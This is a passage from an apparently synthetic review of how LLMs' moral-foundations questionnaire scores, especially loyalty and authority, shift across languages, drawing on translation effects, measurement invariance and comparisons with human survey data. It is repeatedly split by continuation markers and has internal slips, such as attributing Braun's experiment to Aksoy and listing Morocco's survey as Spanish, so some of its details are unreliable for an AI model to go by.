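| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 1.94 | 0.63 | 2.06 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 | 2.07 | 0.78 | 1.64 | 0.98 |
| Mistral NeMo | 1.77 | 0.62 | 1.24 | 0.39 |

Most of the apparent difference in how sensitive GPT-3.5-Turbo's and GPT-4o-mini's loyalty scores are to language comes from how much the general level of each model's answers moves. GPT-3.5-Turbo's raw loyalty range across languages is almost three times GPT-4o-mini's, but after centring it is about one and a half times as large.

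Centring also changes which languages stand out. GPT-3.5-Turbo's highest loyalty score is in Russian before centring and in French afterwards, with Russian third. GPT-4o-mini's centred loyalty score is −0.32 in Japanese and between −0.09 and 0.10 in the other seven languages. Its raw Japanese loyalty score of 3.61 looks unremarkable, but its care, proportionality and authority scores are all at their highest in Japanese. This is the clearest sign in GPT-4o-mini's data of something specific to loyalty, and it would be worth checking the answers item by item. The two binding foundations also differ here, since authority is above the model's average in Japanese and loyalty is below it.

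How the language changes the general level of the scores depends on the model. The mean of the six foundations is highest in Russian for GPT-3.5-Turbo, in Japanese for GPT-4o-mini, in English for Llama 3.1 and in French for Mistral NeMo. It is lowest in Spanish for both OpenAI models, in Chinese for Llama 3.1 and in Arabic for Mistral NeMo. If the models had picked up answering habits from the speakers of each language, the same languages should have the highest general level in every model.

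As a result, even the ranking of models is unstable. GPT-3.5-Turbo has the highest loyalty score of the four models in English and the lowest in Spanish. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) found more stable rankings with a different format. Eleven models chose between two defensible courses of action, so there was no rating scale to use high or low. They answered in English and Russian and at two levels of randomness. The ranking held up across languages, topics, roles and randomness settings, even where scores moved by more than 20% of their scale. The study measured broad cultural values, so the format may not be the only reason for the difference.

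### What centring can get wrong

Centring removes any change common to all six foundations on the assumption that it reflects scale use, so it would also remove a real strengthening of all the model's moral views. Human data are consistent with such a change, since the foundations rise and fall together in most of the countries that Atari and colleagues tested, although acquiescence could also have contributed to that pattern.

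The equality and proportionality scores provide a rough check on whether a model is just choosing higher options in some languages. The equality items favour equal incomes, and the proportionality items favour higher pay for harder work. People can hold both views to some degree, but a move toward one would normally weaken the other. From Spanish to Russian, GPT-3.5-Turbo's equality score rises by 1.03 and its proportionality score by 1.81. A preference for higher options explains this more easily than stronger support for both views. From English to Arabic, however, GPT-4o-mini's equality score rises by 0.67 and its proportionality score falls by 0.48. A uniform shift up or down the scale could not produce these opposite changes.

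In Arabic, GPT-4o-mini's six foundation scores all lie between 3.46 and 3.92, whereas in English they run from 2.79 to 4.90. In Farsi they are nearly as close together as in Arabic. The raw loyalty scores in English and Farsi are almost the same, at 3.92 and 3.89, but in Farsi nearly every foundation scores about 4. Either the model distinguishes less between moral concerns in Farsi, or it tends to pick one option regardless of the question. Centring can't correct for this because it removes a shift in level but not a change in spread. Dividing by the spread would help, but with only six foundation scores, one odd score could distort the result.

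The centred scores also depend on one another because they always add up to zero. If care alone rises by 0.6 points, centred loyalty falls by 0.1, even though no answer to a loyalty item has changed. A centred loyalty score therefore measures only the weight a model gives to loyalty relative to the other five concerns.

Care adds a further distortion because its scores are already near the top of the scale. GPT-3.5-Turbo scores 4.99 on care in both French and Russian. If a lean towards higher answers adds 0.6 points to every other foundation but care has no room to rise, the mean rises by only 0.5 and centred loyalty appears to rise by 0.1. The effect is small here. Leaving care out of the mean changes GPT-3.5-Turbo's loyalty range from 0.63 to 0.61, and GPT-4o-mini's stays at 0.42.

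### Other tests across languages

Few researchers have tested directly whether a model's tendency to agree depends on the language. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. He first offered two neutral options, such as "valid" and "void", then rephrased the choice as a yes/no question. If the models tended to agree as people do, the yes/no version should have produced more answers in favour of the first option.

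In English the opposite happened, and every model answered "no" more often than it had chosen the equivalent neutral option. Four of the five also leaned toward "no" when asked whether they *disagreed*, where "no" means agreement, so they were leaning toward the word itself. German and Polish showed no consistent pattern. For Llama 3.1 8B, which Aksoy also tested, the yes/no version raised the share of negative answers from 14% to 41% in English and lowered it from 55% to 39% in Polish. The texts came from different collections in each language, so language is not the only difference, and a yes/no question is very different from a five-point rating. Even so, the results suggest that a lean measured in English may not be the same in other languages.

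A much broader comparison suggests that scale use is not the whole story. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *AIPsychoBench*, gave six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 21 psychological questionnaires in eight languages. The questionnaires contain 777 questions and yield 112 separate scores. For each score, they measured the deviation from English:

$$\text{deviation} = \frac{\text{score in the other language} - \text{score in English}}{\text{highest possible score}} \times 100\%$$

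In 43 of the 112 cases, the deviation reached between 5% and 20.2% in at least one language, or 0.25 to 1.01 points on a scale that ends at 5. By the same formula, the largest loyalty deviation from English in Aksoy's data is 14% for GPT-4o-mini and 32% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. However, Xie and colleagues averaged over models, which lets opposite shifts cancel.

The largest deviation was in Arabic, on a score for how much a person's self-worth depends on God's love. In Japanese, the models scored 7.5% higher than in English on fear of failure and 6.4% lower on optimism. A general preference for higher options would not push these two scores in opposite directions, so the content of the questions must matter, at least in these cases. However, Xie and colleagues selected these examples because they were striking. The questionnaires were also machine-translated, and people checked only a sample.

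### How far do scores move when the language stays the same?

A difference between languages means little if rewording the questionnaire within one language moves the scores just as far. The size of the movement within a language is called the noise floor. Several things contribute to it:

- **Resampling.** With 100 runs per language, this contributes almost nothing to GPT-4o-mini's scores.
- **Option order.** Reversing the scale changed the profiles of Andersen and Dichas's models, and Didenko and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 chose the option in one position up to 92% of the time.
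- **Instructions.** When Xie and colleagues added an instruction to answer as a person taking a psychological test, scores moved by an average of 3.3% where they rose and 2.1% where they fell. Their smaller language deviations, at 5%, are not far above this.
- **Paraphrase.** The same item in other words can draw a different answer.

More runs address only the first of these. Didenko and colleagues report that, in one analysis, going from 1 run to 20 raised a measure of reliability only from 0.347 to 0.365.

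Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, ran a full noise-floor test, though for social stereotypes. He scored ten open models from 0 to 1 on 362 English items, based on whether they assigned a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its opposite. He then machine-translated the items into seven languages. To measure the noise floor, he reworded the English items by translating them into German, Finnish or Japanese and back, and had a language model rewrite 100 of them.

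Rewording moved a model's average score by about 0.008, and translation into Spanish lowered it by only 0.007. The drops in Korean, Swahili and Hindi were between 0.026 and 0.030, clearly larger than the effect of rewording, while those in French, Chinese and Arabic were borderline. All ten models scored lower in all seven languages, so without the rewording comparison, a reader might have concluded that every language made the models less biased.

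Kumar's floor is low because he averaged over about 360 items. A loyalty score averages over only six, so if the items are equally sensitive to wording, its random variation is nearly eight times as large.

Suppose loyalty never changes, but the wording of each item in each language shifts the answer up or down by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The centred loyalty scores in eight languages would then span about 0.42 points on average, which is GPT-4o-mini's range. GPT-3.5-Turbo's range of 0.63 would require a standard deviation of about 0.6.

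It is hard to say whether wording effects are that large. If the standard deviation is 0.4 in each language, the difference between two versions of an item has a standard deviation of about 0.57. In Kumar's data, the changes from rewording had a standard deviation of 0.20, a fifth of the possible range. That would be 0.8 points on MFQ-2, so wording could explain both ranges. But his models were small, and the scores came from sentence probabilities. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found less movement between Lithuanian and English, an average drift of 0.26 points per item. If MFQ-2 items drifted that much, chance wording effects would account for perhaps half of GPT-4o-mini's range. Their models answered as specific employees, though, which may have steadied the answers.

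A researcher could test this directly and easily by giving one model eight English versions of MFQ-2, with reworded items and instructions and with the options in different orders. The range of centred loyalty across eight languages would have to exceed the range across these versions to suggest an effect of language. The number of versions should match the number of languages because the range tends to grow as more scores are included. If GPT-4o-mini's centred loyalty varied by 0.4 points across the eight English versions, its variation across languages would need no cultural explanation.

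## Can translation and item wording produce the differences?

If the answers to the three MFQ-2 items about one's country each rise by one point, the loyalty score rises by half a point. Wording effects in a few items could therefore produce differences as large as many of those Aksoy found between languages. It is hard to tell whether they did, because a translation can keep the meaning of a statement and still make it easier or harder to agree with.

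### Three levels of comparability

Psychologists who compare groups first ask whether the questionnaire has measurement invariance, meaning that it measures the same thing on the same scale in both. They usually start from an equation for a single answer. Let $\eta$ be a person's loyalty, with 0 as the average. The person's answer to item $i$ in language $l$ is

$$Y_{il} = \tau_{il} + \lambda_{il}\,\eta + \text{noise}$$

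The loading $\lambda$ is the number of points by which the answer rises when loyalty rises by one unit. The intercept $\tau$ is the typical answer of someone with average loyalty. There are three main levels of invariance, each stricter than the last:

- Configural invariance requires the same items to belong together in both languages. The six loyalty items must follow one common factor, but the loadings can differ.
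- Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, so that a given increase in loyalty moves the answer by the same amount in both languages.
- Scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts, so that equally loyal people give the same answer on average. Without it, a difference between two groups' mean scores need not be a difference in loyalty.

Take the item about defending one's country "if called upon", and suppose two translators handle it badly. The one for language B picks a verb that means taking up arms. The one for language C picks a verb so vague that it could mean speaking well of the country abroad. With invented numbers, the typical answers might be:

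| Version of the item | Low loyalty ($\eta=-1$) | Average loyalty ($\eta=0$) | High loyalty ($\eta=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English ($\tau=3.5$, $\lambda=0.8$) | 2.7 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Language B ($\tau=3.0$, $\lambda=0.8$) | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Language C ($\tau=3.5$, $\lambda=0.4$) | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.9 |

In language B, everyone answers the item half a point lower than an equally loyal English speaker. The loadings match, so the item meets the metric requirement but not the scalar one. In language C, the loadings differ too, and the item barely separates loyal people from disloyal ones.

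Both translations show differential item functioning, meaning that equally loyal people answer the item differently depending on the language. Researchers detect it by matching respondents on their answers to the other loyalty items and comparing their answers to this one. The method works well when only one or two items have the problem, but badly if the translator's word for "loyal" is colder than the English one, because that word affects three of the six items. The data then show that the two sets of three items give different results, but not which set is right. If all six items become equally harder to endorse, the method can't detect the problem, and the lower scores look like lower loyalty.

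These tests are harder to apply to a language model, because a single model has only one value of $\eta$ in each language. Its six answers can't distinguish a change in $\eta$ from a change in the intercepts, however many times the model is run. A researcher would need many different models, each answering in both languages. Even the 20 models that Haslett and colleagues tested are few, since factor analyses of people usually use hundreds of respondents.

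Evidence from people is therefore only a partial guide. A translation that works for Iranians could still affect a model differently, because a word that human readers pass over might change the model's answers. But if a questionnaire doesn't give comparable scores even for people, there is little reason to trust it to do so for models.

### How the questionnaire performs in different countries

Atari and colleagues note that the MFQ-1 scales often fall below 0.70, the usual threshold for internal consistency, and that loyalty and authority typically do so outside WEIRD populations. They also cite a study which found that raw scores from Iran and the United States can't be compared directly, because people in the two countries differ in how they respond to the items.

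The broadest test they cite covered students in 27 countries, who answered a 20-item short form with four items per foundation. The researchers first fitted the five-factor model separately in nine countries, and it failed in all of them. In each, the estimated correlation between at least two foundations exceeded 1, which is impossible and usually means that the data contain fewer distinct factors than the model assumes. A revised model ran in six of the next nine countries but only two of the last nine, or three after a further change. The model therefore failed at the configural level, which is tested before equal loadings or intercepts.

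When the researchers pooled the first nine countries, only 10 of the 20 items had their highest loading on the intended factor. Loyalty did especially badly. The item on love of one's country had a loading of 0.88 on the loyalty factor, but the other three loyalty items belonged elsewhere:

- Betraying one's group went with the purity items.
- Pride in one's country's history went with a mixed set of statements about authority and purity.
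- Loyalty to family members went with the same mixed set, and its loading on the loyalty factor was only 0.06.

Of the four authority items, those on children's respect for authority and on separate roles for men and women stayed with their factor, while those on respect for authority and on a society's traditions did not.

Translation can't be the only cause of these failures, because the five-factor model also failed among students in the United States, India and Kenya, who answered in English. The question format probably contributed, since most of the new factors consisted almost entirely of either relevance ratings or agreement statements. MFQ-2 uses only one format, so it doesn't have this problem.

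Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz also used a short form of MFQ-1 in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* (2019), but their results from 30 societies supported the five foundations, though the items' loadings differed between WEIRD and non-WEIRD cultures. The two studies disagree about configural invariance, and neither justifies comparing average loyalty scores across cultures, which requires equal loadings and intercepts.

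The evidence for MFQ-2 is better. Atari and colleagues tested it in 19 populations with several methods, including alignment, and concluded that the questionnaire performs well across cultures. Alignment estimates the group means that leave most items' loadings and intercepts nearly equal across populations, and it allows a few to differ more. This is a reasonable standard for comparing populations, but some items could still work differently in particular languages.

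Whether a questionnaire appears comparable across groups can depend on the test used. *Measurement invariance of the moral vitalism scale across 28 cultural groups* (2020) tested a five-item questionnaire about whether good and evil are real forces in the world. Exact tests gave only marginal support for metric invariance, and only when some items were allowed to differ. An approximate method supported scalar invariance, again with exceptions, so the researchers considered the groups' averages comparable. A short moral questionnaire can therefore work in many languages, at least by the more lenient standard.

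In MFQ-2, the items with the weakest loadings are the most suspect. These are the loyalty items about a sports team and about pride in a community member, and the authority item about a strong leader. Answers to them depend mostly on something other than the foundation they are meant to measure. That other influence could easily vary with the language, although a weak loading doesn't prove that it does.

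### How a few words can move the score

A half-point change in loyalty is large compared with the language differences that remain after centring. If no other foundation changes, it moves centred loyalty by about 0.42, which is GPT-4o-mini's entire range across eight languages. The three country items would each have to move by about 1.5 points to produce GPT-3.5-Turbo's centred range of 0.63.

A drop of about 0.8 points on each of the three country items would be enough to explain GPT-4o-mini's unusually low centred loyalty in Japanese. The word for "loyalty" is one to check, because the common Japanese word *chūsei* has overtones of allegiance to a lord or to the state that the English "loyalty to a sports team" lacks.

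Several other words in the loyalty and authority items have no neutral equivalent in some languages, or have several equivalents with different political or religious associations. The table gives examples of the choices a translator faces. The official translations may use different words and would need checking item by item.

| English word | Possible translations | How they differ |
|---|---|---|
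| country | Russian *strana*, *rodina*, *gosudarstvo* | the neutral word; the motherland; the state |
| community | Arabic *mujtamaʿ*, *umma* | society in general; a nation, and above all the community of Muslims |
| obedience | Chinese *fucong*, *tinghua*, *xiaoshun* | submitting to orders; a child's good behaviour; devotion to one's parents |
| strong leader | Russian *lider*, *vozhd* | a modern loanword; a word closely tied to Lenin and Stalin |
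| strong leader | Farsi *rahbar* | the ordinary word for a leader, and also the title of Iran's Supreme Leader |

A good translator can avoid *vozhd*. The Farsi case is harder because the ordinary word is also the political title, and a model trained on Farsi news will have seen it used that way very often. If the model then gives the statement about a strong leader a low rating, it is debatable whether the cause is wording or culture, because the association comes from real Iranian politics. But the association is with one man's office, so the lower authority score is not evidence of a weaker commitment to parents, elders and tradition.

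The answer labels also have to be translated, and translation can make a label weaker or stronger. In the English MFQ-2, "moderately describes me" is followed by "describes me fairly well", and many readers would have to think about which is stronger. French *assez bien* is a natural translation of "fairly well", but it is also the lowest honours grade in French schools. A change in a label's strength affects all 36 items, so it works like a change in scale use, and centring removes part of it.

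Centring can't remove all of this effect, because a model's scores for different foundations fall at different points on the scale. Suppose a model answers 5 to every care item and 4 to every loyalty item. In a second language, the fourth label is so emphatic that the model chooses the third for half of the loyalty items. Its loyalty score falls to 3.5, while care stays at 5. GPT-4o-mini's loyalty score in English is 3.92, close to the fourth label, so the translation of that label could matter more for loyalty than for most other foundations.

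The loyalty items don't name a country, so even with a perfect translation, a model may infer one from the language. Suppose it would rate defending a country at 4 in the abstract but at 2 if the country were Russia. If it answers about Russia in half of its Russian runs and in the abstract in the rest, its average on that item is 3. The country's current situation may matter too, since a statement about defending it "if called upon" reads differently in Russian after the 2022 mobilization than before. Experiments that name a country in the prompt can separate this effect from the effect of the language.

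### A moral direction in five languages

In *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, Katharina Hämmerl and her colleagues ran one of the first tests of MFQ-1 in several languages. Their study gives the most detailed picture of how wording can distort a model's scores. They tested six encoder models, which turn text into a list of numbers (a vector) and don't write replies. One was XLM-R, a multilingual model with 125 million parameters, and the other five were each trained on a single language: Arabic, Chinese, Czech, English or German.

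An encoder can't choose an answer option, so they scored the items in another way:

1. They placed verbs for good and bad actions into ten question templates, such as "Should I [verb]?", and had the model turn each question into a vector. They averaged the ten vectors for each verb.
2. They looked for the direction in which the verbs' vectors differed most. Since only the verb changed, this direction mostly separated good actions from bad ones. They called it the moral direction and scaled it so that the verbs lay between −1 (very bad) and 1 (very good).
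3. They measured where each questionnaire item fell along this direction.
4. They averaged the items of each foundation.

The method needed models that represent whole sentences well. Without extra training for this, XLM-R's scores correlated with people's judgements of the same short phrases at between −0.30 and 0.10. After training on sentence pairs in all five languages, the correlations rose to between 0.74 and 0.86. They were lowest for Czech and Arabic, the two languages with the least text in XLM-R's training data.

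Longer statements caused more problems when Hämmerl and colleagues compared film and television subtitles in English, German and Czech. They inspected the 500 sentence pairs with the largest score differences for each combination of models, so the errors below are extreme cases. The scores are from XLM-R.

| Sentence | English version | Score of the original | Score of the English |
|---|---|---|---|
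| *Pures Gift.* (German) | Pure poison. | 0.65 | −0.69 |
| *Ich erwürg dich!* (German) | I'll strangle you! | 0.90 | −0.62 |
| *Verräter wie Sie!* (German) | Traitors like you! | −0.39 | 0.72 |
| *Jste vrah!* (Czech) | You're a murderer! | 0.38 | −0.77 |

The German word *Gift* means poison, and XLM-R probably treated it as the English "gift". The model trained only on German scored the same phrase −0.61, so the mistake came from mixing languages. The sentence about traitors is the closest to loyalty, and its English score is wrong, most likely because "like you" usually occurs in friendly sentences. A study that treats English as the correct baseline would have concluded that the German score was wrong.

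Poor translation also contributed to the differences. Before the team removed badly matched subtitles, worse translations tended to have larger differences between XLM-R's German and English scores, with a correlation of −0.28 between translation quality and the size of the difference. Removing those subtitles weakened the correlation to −0.10.

The team had to rewrite much of the questionnaire. The relevance questions were too complex, so "Whether or not someone suffered emotionally" became "Someone suffered emotionally", with a reversed score. The models also handled negation badly, so "Someone showed a lack of loyalty" became "Someone showed loyalty". The item about a soldier who obeys orders out of duty became one about a soldier who disobeys, again with a reversed score. The team made the same changes by hand in the other languages and acknowledged that the changes may have altered what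 the statements imply.

None of the resulting profiles matched the average answers of people in Germany, the Czech Republic, the United States or China, even in the relative importance of the foundations. Scores sometimes differed considerably between languages, but not in ways that cultural differences would predict. The human data were a weak standard, since most came from universities and leaned left, and there was no Arabic sample. In the three Western countries, individuals or political camps also seemed to differ more than the countries did. But the models also failed a simpler test, since their answers to the unscored control statement that it is better to do good than to do bad ranged from −0.55 to only slightly positive. Hämmerl and colleagues note that in a real survey, such respondents might not have counted as serious.

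Much of this is due to the method. The moral direction measures how positive a statement is, whereas MFQ-1 respondents rate how relevant a concern is or how far they agree with a statement. A high loyalty score in this study means that a small encoder rates sentences such as "Someone showed loyalty" as positive. It is little evidence of how much weight loyalty would have against care. Current chat models also handle negation far better than that encoder, and they are very unlikely to misread a word for poison as a word for a present.

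Sensitivity to individual words is more likely to have persisted. In Braun's experiments, chat models favored the word "no" even where it meant agreement. Models also still interpret the same sentence differently in different languages. In an example from Farid and colleagues, someone stops exercising with a trainer because the trainer has overworked herself and is taking a break. Asked whether this was a fair reason, a model answered yes in English and Chinese, explaining that the trainer needed rest. In Arabic, it answered no, explaining that she could no longer train effectively. In Russian, it answered yes but suggested that the trainer was inefficient. A questionnaire that records only the rating would show the difference in Arabic but not the one in Russian.

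### Does preserved meaning make the scores comparable?

There is good evidence that gross translation errors are not the main cause of the differences in chat models' scores. Aksoy used official translations of MFQ-2, which should be more reliable than machine translations. Teams that adapt questionnaires commonly check them by back-translation, in which a second translator puts the text back into English for comparison with the original. This easily catches a false friend such as German *Gift*, which means "poison". It is worse at catching differences in tone, because *lider*, *vozhd* and *rahbar* all come back as "leader". MFQ-1 failed its 27-country test even though the items had been back-translated.

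A researcher could also use back-translation as an experiment, by translating the official Russian items back into English and giving them to the same model. If the model's loyalty score moved from its value on the original English items toward its value on the Russian ones, the wording would be at least partly responsible. If the score did not change, the cause would have to be either the language itself or something that back-translation loses, such as tone.

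Farid and colleagues checked whether their machine translations of moral dilemmas kept the original meaning. They sorted the dilemmas into three groups: those all models got right in every language, those all models got wrong in every language, and those all models got right only in the original language. If bad translations had caused the errors, the third group's translations should have strayed further from the originals. The researchers used LaBSE, software that represents sentences from many languages as vectors, to plot ten random dilemmas from each group. In all three groups, the versions of each dilemma lay close together and apart from other dilemmas.

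This makes large changes of meaning unlikely. But a plot of ten dilemmas per group is a coarse check, and LaBSE's developers trained it to place translations close together. The dilemmas are also longer than questionnaire items, so one badly chosen word matters less in them. Farid and colleagues warn that a translation can be literally accurate and still lose cultural assumptions or connotations. When they translated a dictionary of moral words and then back again, the average similarity to the original words ranged from 0.81 for Hindi to 0.68 for Arabic.

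The stronger evidence comes from the untranslated dilemmas. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the local judgements, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi, so models can perform very differently across languages without any translation. But weaker command of Arabic and Hindi could produce the same gap, and the result doesn't rule out an effect of translation on questionnaire scores.

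The largest test of whether moral content survives translation is *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (Skórski, 2026), which used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to translate 51,744 English posts from Reddit and Twitter into Polish. English-speaking annotators had already marked which moral foundations each post expressed. The average LaBSE similarity between a post and its translation was 0.89, compared with about 0.30 for random pairs.

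He then trained one simple classifier to detect each foundation in the English posts and another to detect it in the Polish ones. He measured their accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a post with the foundation gets a higher score than a post without it:

| | English | Polish | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty, Reddit | 0.785 | 0.775 | 0.010 |
| Loyalty, Twitter | 0.806 | 0.792 | 0.014 |
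| Authority, Reddit | 0.801 | 0.785 | 0.016 |
| Authority, Twitter | 0.837 | 0.818 | 0.019 |

The differences are small and are largest for authority. The Polish posts are translations of English ones and keep the English annotators' labels, so the comparison includes no Polish speaker's view of authority. The gap has to come from the translation or from how well the software represents Polish. Skórski attributes it to cultural differences in how Poles express authority, but his design can't support that explanation.

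His results show that a translated post about loyalty is still recognizably about loyalty. That isn't enough for a questionnaire, because its score depends on how strongly respondents agree with each statement. "It bothers me when people have no loyalty to their country" and "It enrages me when people have no loyalty to their country" express the same moral concern, and similarity software would place them close together, but far more people would agree with the first. Survey researchers would call the second item more difficult, meaning that a respondent needs more loyalty to rate it highly.

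The AUC depends only on the order of the posts, so it can't detect a uniform change in difficulty. If translation made every post about loyalty or disloyalty a little milder, the posts could stay in the same order, leaving the AUC unchanged. Training a separate classifier for each language makes the change even harder to detect, because each classifier adjusts to how strongly the posts in its training data are worded.

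Skórski found such shifts in tone. In one post, the neutral phrase "sleeping with her" became a much coarser Polish verb. Such a change hardly affects whether a classifier recognizes the post's topic. But a similar change that lowered the answer to one statement on a six-item loyalty scale by a full point would lower the loyalty score by 0.17, even if the translation preserved the statement's meaning.

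## Do the shifts match the values of people who speak each language?

For six of Aksoy's eight languages, the models' scores can be compared with people's answers to MFQ-2. Arabic speakers have the highest average loyalty score of the six groups and Japanese speakers the lowest. Three of the four models Aksoy tested score lower on loyalty in Arabic than in Japanese. The fourth, GPT-4o-mini, scores 0.07 points higher in Arabic, but the gap between Arabic and Japanese speakers is 1.55 points.

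### What the cultural explanation predicts

If a model picks up the values of the people whose texts it learned from, three things should follow:

- A model's loyalty and authority scores should be highest in the languages whose speakers score highest.
- Different models should put the languages in much the same order, because the speakers are the same whichever model answers.
- The order should survive centring. If it doesn't, it may only show in which languages the model gives higher answers to everything.

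The second prediction can be shown to fail even for languages with no human data. Of the eight languages, Farsi has the second-highest loyalty score in GPT-4o-mini but the sixth-highest in GPT-3.5-Turbo, so at least one of the models must rank Farsi speakers' loyalty incorrectly.

### How people in 19 nations answered

The best human benchmark is the 19-nation survey from which Atari and colleagues chose the final MFQ-2 items. In May 2021, they surveyed 3,902 people through Qualtrics, a company that runs online survey panels. They aimed for 200 people per nation, stratified by age, gender and political orientation. A translation company produced the local versions, and independent bilingual researchers checked them. The table gives the national means on the 1-to-5 scale.

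| Nation | Survey language | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | Arabic | 4.42 | 4.18 | 4.19 |
| Saudi Arabia | Arabic | 4.20 | 4.07 | 3.98 |
| Morocco | Spanish (as listed) | 4.16 | 3.95 | 3.93 |
| Nigeria | English | 4.11 | 4.21 | 3.80 |
| United Arab Emirates | Arabic | 4.02 | 3.91 | 3.74 |
| Kenya | English | 3.95 | 4.07 | 3.58 |
| Russia | Russian | 3.87 | 3.68 | 3.25 |
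| France | French | 3.86 | 3.88 | 3.09 |
| South Africa | English | 3.85 | 4.00 | 3.40 |
| Mexico | Spanish | 3.78 | 3.94 | 2.81 |
| Peru | Spanish | 3.73 | 3.81 | 3.00 |
| Colombia | Spanish | 3.67 | 3.84 | 2.98 |
| Belgium | French | 3.62 | 3.70 | 3.01 |
| Argentina | Spanish | 3.58 | 3.67 | 2.60 |
| Switzerland | French | 3.58 | 3.52 | 2.95 |
| Chile | Spanish | 3.45 | 3.67 | 2.54 |
| Ireland | English | 3.29 | 3.49 | 2.51 |
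| New Zealand | English | 3.22 | 3.48 | 2.58 |
| Japan | Japanese | 2.66 | 2.67 | 2.63 |

Each loyalty mean has a standard error of between 0.04 and 0.07, so the order of neighbouring countries in the table means little.

People in less WEIRD societies tend to score higher on all three binding foundations. Atari and colleagues had a measure of cultural distance from the United States for 14 of the nations, ranging from 0.053 for New Zealand to 0.234 for Egypt. Greater distance correlated with higher scores on loyalty (r = 0.25), authority (r = 0.15) and especially purity (r = 0.43). *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community* summarizes the loyalty and purity results the same way, with Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Morocco at the high end. Japan is a large exception, because it is further from the United States than Mexico is but has by far the lowest loyalty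 score.

All four models show the opposite pattern, with a higher average loyalty score in the languages Aksoy counts as WEIRD than in the rest. If Russian is moved to the other group, though, GPT-4o-mini's two averages are practically equal, at 3.63 and 3.64.

Some of these national means are more comparable than others. Atari and colleagues used an alignment test, which a foundation passes if no more than 25% of its item parameters differ between nations. For the intercepts, 16.7% differed for authority and 24.6% for loyalty, so loyalty only just passed. Purity failed with 39.5%, and the team advises caution in comparing national purity scores. The comparisons below therefore cover only loyalty and authority.

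### Why similar averages don't show a match

Aksoy compared the models with people directly. She randomly selected 100 people for each of six languages from Atari and colleagues' data, leaving out Chinese and Farsi because there were too few data. The 19-nation survey included neither China nor Iran. An earlier stage included Iran, but only 100 people there took part, and they answered a pool of 90 candidate items, according to the supplement to Atari and colleagues' paper.

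For each model and foundation, Aksoy then tested whether people and the model differed on average, with all languages pooled. The F-statistic measures the difference between the two averages relative to the variation around them, and chance alone typically gives a value near 1. On loyalty, GPT-4o-mini (F = 1.02, p = 0.31) and GPT-3.5-Turbo (F = 0.98, p = 0.32) did not differ significantly from people, while Llama 3.1 (F = 83) and Mistral NeMo (F = 167) clearly did. On authority, only GPT-4o-mini did not differ significantly (F = 2.53, p = 0.11). Aksoy concludes that the GPT models align better with people.

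The result is different when the scores are compared language by language. In the next table, the column for people shows the average of the national means for each language, excluding Morocco.

| Loyalty | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 | Mistral NeMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 4.21 | 2.78 | 3.68 | 2.38 | 1.95 |
| Russian | 3.87 | 4.40 | 3.79 | 3.27 | 3.32 |
| French | 3.69 | 4.28 | 3.75 | 3.37 | 3.72 |
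| English | 3.68 | 4.06 | 3.92 | 3.96 | 2.93 |
| Spanish | 3.64 | 2.46 | 3.21 | 2.84 | 2.61 |
| Japanese | 2.66 | 3.40 | 3.61 | 3.36 | 3.36 |
| **Average** | **3.63** | **3.56** | **3.66** | **3.20** | **2.98** |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's average is within 0.07 points of people's because large errors cancel. Its scores are 1.43 points too low in Arabic and 1.18 too low in Spanish, but between 0.38 and 0.74 too high in the other four languages. GPT-4o-mini's errors are smaller. Its scores are close to people's in French and Russian, but 0.53 too low in Arabic and 0.95 too high in Japanese. The pooled test compares only the bottom row, so it can't detect these errors.

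The pooled test, which combines all the languages, is also easy to pass. A program that ignored the items and always scored 3.63 on loyalty would pass it. The program's average error per language would be 0.32 points, compared with 0.38 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.81 for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

Aksoy notes that the models' scores differ most from people's in Arabic and Japanese, and suggests that these languages are poorly represented in the training data. That may be part of the reason. But Arabic and Japanese speakers are also the two groups furthest from the overall human average, so a model that gave middling answers in every language would differ most from these two groups, however much Arabic and Japanese text it was trained on.

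### Do the rankings agree?

A model could score too high or too low throughout and still put the languages in the right order. The usual measure for this is Spearman's rank correlation. With $n$ languages, and $d$ as the difference between a language's rank among people and its rank for the model,

$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

It is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For loyalty, people's scores rank the languages 1 to 6 in the order of the table, and GPT-4o-mini's scores rank them 4, 2, 3, 1, 6 and 5. The squared differences are 9, 0, 0, 9, 1 and 1, which sum to 20, so the correlation is 1 − 120/210, or 0.43.

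The same calculation for every model, with and without centring both the people's scores and the model's, gives these correlations:

| Correlation with people | Loyalty, raw | Loyalty, centred | Authority, raw | Authority, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.31 | −0.43 | −0.43 | −0.89 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.43 | −0.14 | −0.09 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 | −0.37 | −0.31 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| Mistral NeMo | −0.31 | −0.94 | −0.71 | −0.26 |

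Eleven of the 16 correlations are negative, and no model has a positive correlation in all four columns. The small encoders that Hämmerl and colleagues tested with the older questionnaire didn't match national averages either.

These correlations are very uncertain, though. With six languages, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. The approximate 95% interval for GPT-4o-mini's 0.43 runs from about −0.6 to 0.9, which includes both a strong match and a fairly strong mismatch. Near-ties add to the uncertainty. French, English and Spanish speakers differ by less than 0.05 points on loyalty, so their order is close to arbitrary. Llama 3.1's centred loyalty scores in Japanese and Spanish differ by less than 0.01, and swapping their ranks would change its correlation from −0.31 to −0.03.

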